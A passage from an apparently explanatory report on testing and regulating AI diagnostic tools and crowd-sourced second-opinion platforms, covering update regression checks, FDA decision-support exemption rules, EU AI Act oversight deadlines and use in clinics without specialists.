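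Clinics need a similar routine once the tool is in regular use. The FDA paper suggests repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of the tool's real advice, and watching for a gradual decline in performance. Performance can decline even if the tool hasn't been updated, for example when a clinic starts seeing patients from a new area.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of an update. Suppose the old version gets 320 of 400 stored cases right and the new one gets 332. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and made 18 new ones. Clinicians may have learned to trust the tool on cases like those 18, so someone should read each of them before the switch. If they include several missed heart attacks, the clinic should keep the old version.

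The supplier may also change a model without telling anyone. The founder of Innolitics proposes rerunning a set of test cases every night and comparing the answers, which should catch large changes. An LLM's answers vary from run to run, so the clinic must first measure the normal variation. The clinic also needs fresh cases from time to time, since old ones can end up in a new model's training data.

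### Extra tests for a crowd

A platform that collects doctors' opinions needs tests that a model does not, because the doctors answering on Monday morning may differ from those answering on Saturday night, with no version number to mark the change.

- **Response time.** The clinic should measure how long it takes to get a usable merged list, including at night and at weekends. The slowest tenth of cases matters more than the median if urgent questions are among them. The process should stop if too many lists arrive after the clinician has had to act.
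- **Who answers.** The platform should verify qualifications and report how many different people answer, in which specialties and at what stage of training. A service that depends on a few enthusiasts can fail when two of them go on holiday.
- **Harmful items.** Reviewers should count potentially harmful suggestions near the top of the merged list and compare them with those from a single colleague, since merging collects bad suggestions along with good ones.
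- **Privacy.** Removing a name may not be enough when the case describes a rare disease in a small town. Someone should try to identify patients from a sample of posts, including the images, before the platform sends real cases to strangers.
- **Responsibility.** A written agreement should say who checks the advice, who corrects a dangerous answer, and whether volunteers have any duty to the patient.

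The clinic can test all but the last of these during silent running by submitting real cases, with suitable permission, and holding back the replies. It can also mix in old cases with known answers to check whether accuracy changes over time. It should keep the number of old cases small because they use up volunteers' goodwill.

Responsibility is harder to assign for a crowd than for a model. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, the groups argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. A crowd platform's owner could reasonably be responsible for checking members' qualifications and for how the software merges their answers. But the owner didn't write the advice, and most of the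 volunteers who did will never learn what happened to the patient. In practice, the clinician who asked will probably carry most of the responsibility unless a contract assigns it to someone else.

### What American rules require

Many diagnostic tools can go on sale in the United States without any FDA review. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

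1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the waveform of a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

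A tool that reads typed notes and gives a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses can meet all four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), includes prioritised lists among the outputs that satisfy the third condition. A tool that names a single diagnosis fails that condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

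The exemption doesn't cover software that reads X-rays, which remains a device. Software that warns of a stroke or sepsis also remains a device, because the clinician has too little time to check the warning. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, so a service that gives software-generated diagnoses directly to patients can't rely on it.

General LLMs are harder to classify. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes an example of a tool that remains a device and bases a specific diagnosis on information that can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. An LLM trained on much of the internet might fit that description, but one that cites a guideline for each suggestion has a better case for exemption.

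The fourth condition is the FDA's main protection against automation bias, which the guidance discusses at length. Faruq and Deoras list what the maker should explain in plain language, including the data behind the tool and the results of its validation studies. This information can help a hospital choose a tool, but it probably does little to protect an individual patient, since clinicians in the experiments often followed wrong advice even when it came with an explanation. An exempt tool therefore needs a local reliance test as much as a regulated one does.

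On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The August discussion paper might eventually lead to replacement guidance for generative AI, but the FDA says that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500, and their advice differed widely. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

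The paper's most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from lower costs, but the argument has some merit for software that changes every few months.

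Monitoring finds harm only after patients have suffered it, and only if someone follows them up. An extra death among several thousand patients is harder to notice than a falling score on stored cases, especially without a comparison group. The exchange makes sense for a tool that reminds doctors of possible diagnoses, if its maker must collect outcomes and can withdraw the tool quickly. It is much harder to defend for software that starts treatment on its own. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

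### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act directly requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but as of December 2026 this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

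*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, a year later than planned. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency. The legislators gave late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay.

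Tools already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore gain from launching a tool before August 2028 and then changing it as little as possible. This is probably unrealistic for LLM tools, although it may be unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change.

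Until then, the EU's medical device law applies. Diagnostic software usually needs a clinical evaluation and an assessment by an outside body before sale, but the law doesn't require a randomised trial showing that patients do better. Prof. Valmed had its CE mark before the ALLIANCE trial found that doctors using it were no more accurate than colleagues with other resources.

The AI Act also requires clinics to support their staff's understanding of AI. Clinics previously had to ensure that staff knew enough, but the July regulation requires only measures that help them learn. A short course might satisfy the law, but given the results of the Lahore experiment, clinics should not assume it will make doctors catch the tool's mistakes.

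The oversight duty may never apply to medical devices in its present form. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that negotiators kept medical devices under the high-risk rules in the 2026 changes. But a separate proposal from December 2025 would remove the high-risk requirements for these devices and let the Commission add specific ones later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. A hospital signing a long contract should therefore write human oversight into it now. It can ask for stored first answers, a way to switch the tool off, and notice of updates.

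### Clinics without specialists

This testing takes time, and some patients have little time or few alternatives. If a clinic has no specialist within reach, the fair comparison is between the tool and no second opinion. A tool that is a poor substitute for a cardiologist could still help a clinical officer working alone. If the best estimate from Kenya is right, Penda's patients would have about 2,000 more treatment failures each year without the tool.

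The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, makes a similar argument about regulation in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It lists wider access to care in underserved communities among the benefits of generative AI devices, and warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber's members include companies that make and sell these devices, but delay would still hurt patients.

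A shortage of medical staff makes a diagnostic tool's mistakes more dangerous. In a teaching hospital, a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a specialist may check a wrong suggestion before it reaches the patient, but in a remote clinic there may be nobody to check it. The tool may also make more mistakes there, because local diseases, drugs and abbreviations are less common in its training data. If patients can't afford to return or go to a hospital, the clinic may never learn that the advice was wrong.

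A clinic can address both arguments by shortening the wait while keeping the tests that find local mistakes. Checking 400 stored cases and running the tool silently for a few weeks would cause patients little delay. If the results are good, the clinic can start supervised use, with a remote doctor reviewing the riskiest cases, without waiting for a large trial. A tool that fails on local cases should not be used, even where there is no specialist, because its advice could make care worse.

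A health system can also collect evidence while it expands access. It can rarely install a tool in 40 clinics at once, so it can draw lots to decide which 20 go first and use the others as a comparison until their turn. Choosing the order by lot doesn't lengthen the rollout. The system must follow patients in both groups, however, which costs money that a poor clinic may not have. The companies selling the tool, or the donors paying for it, should include that cost in the project's budget.
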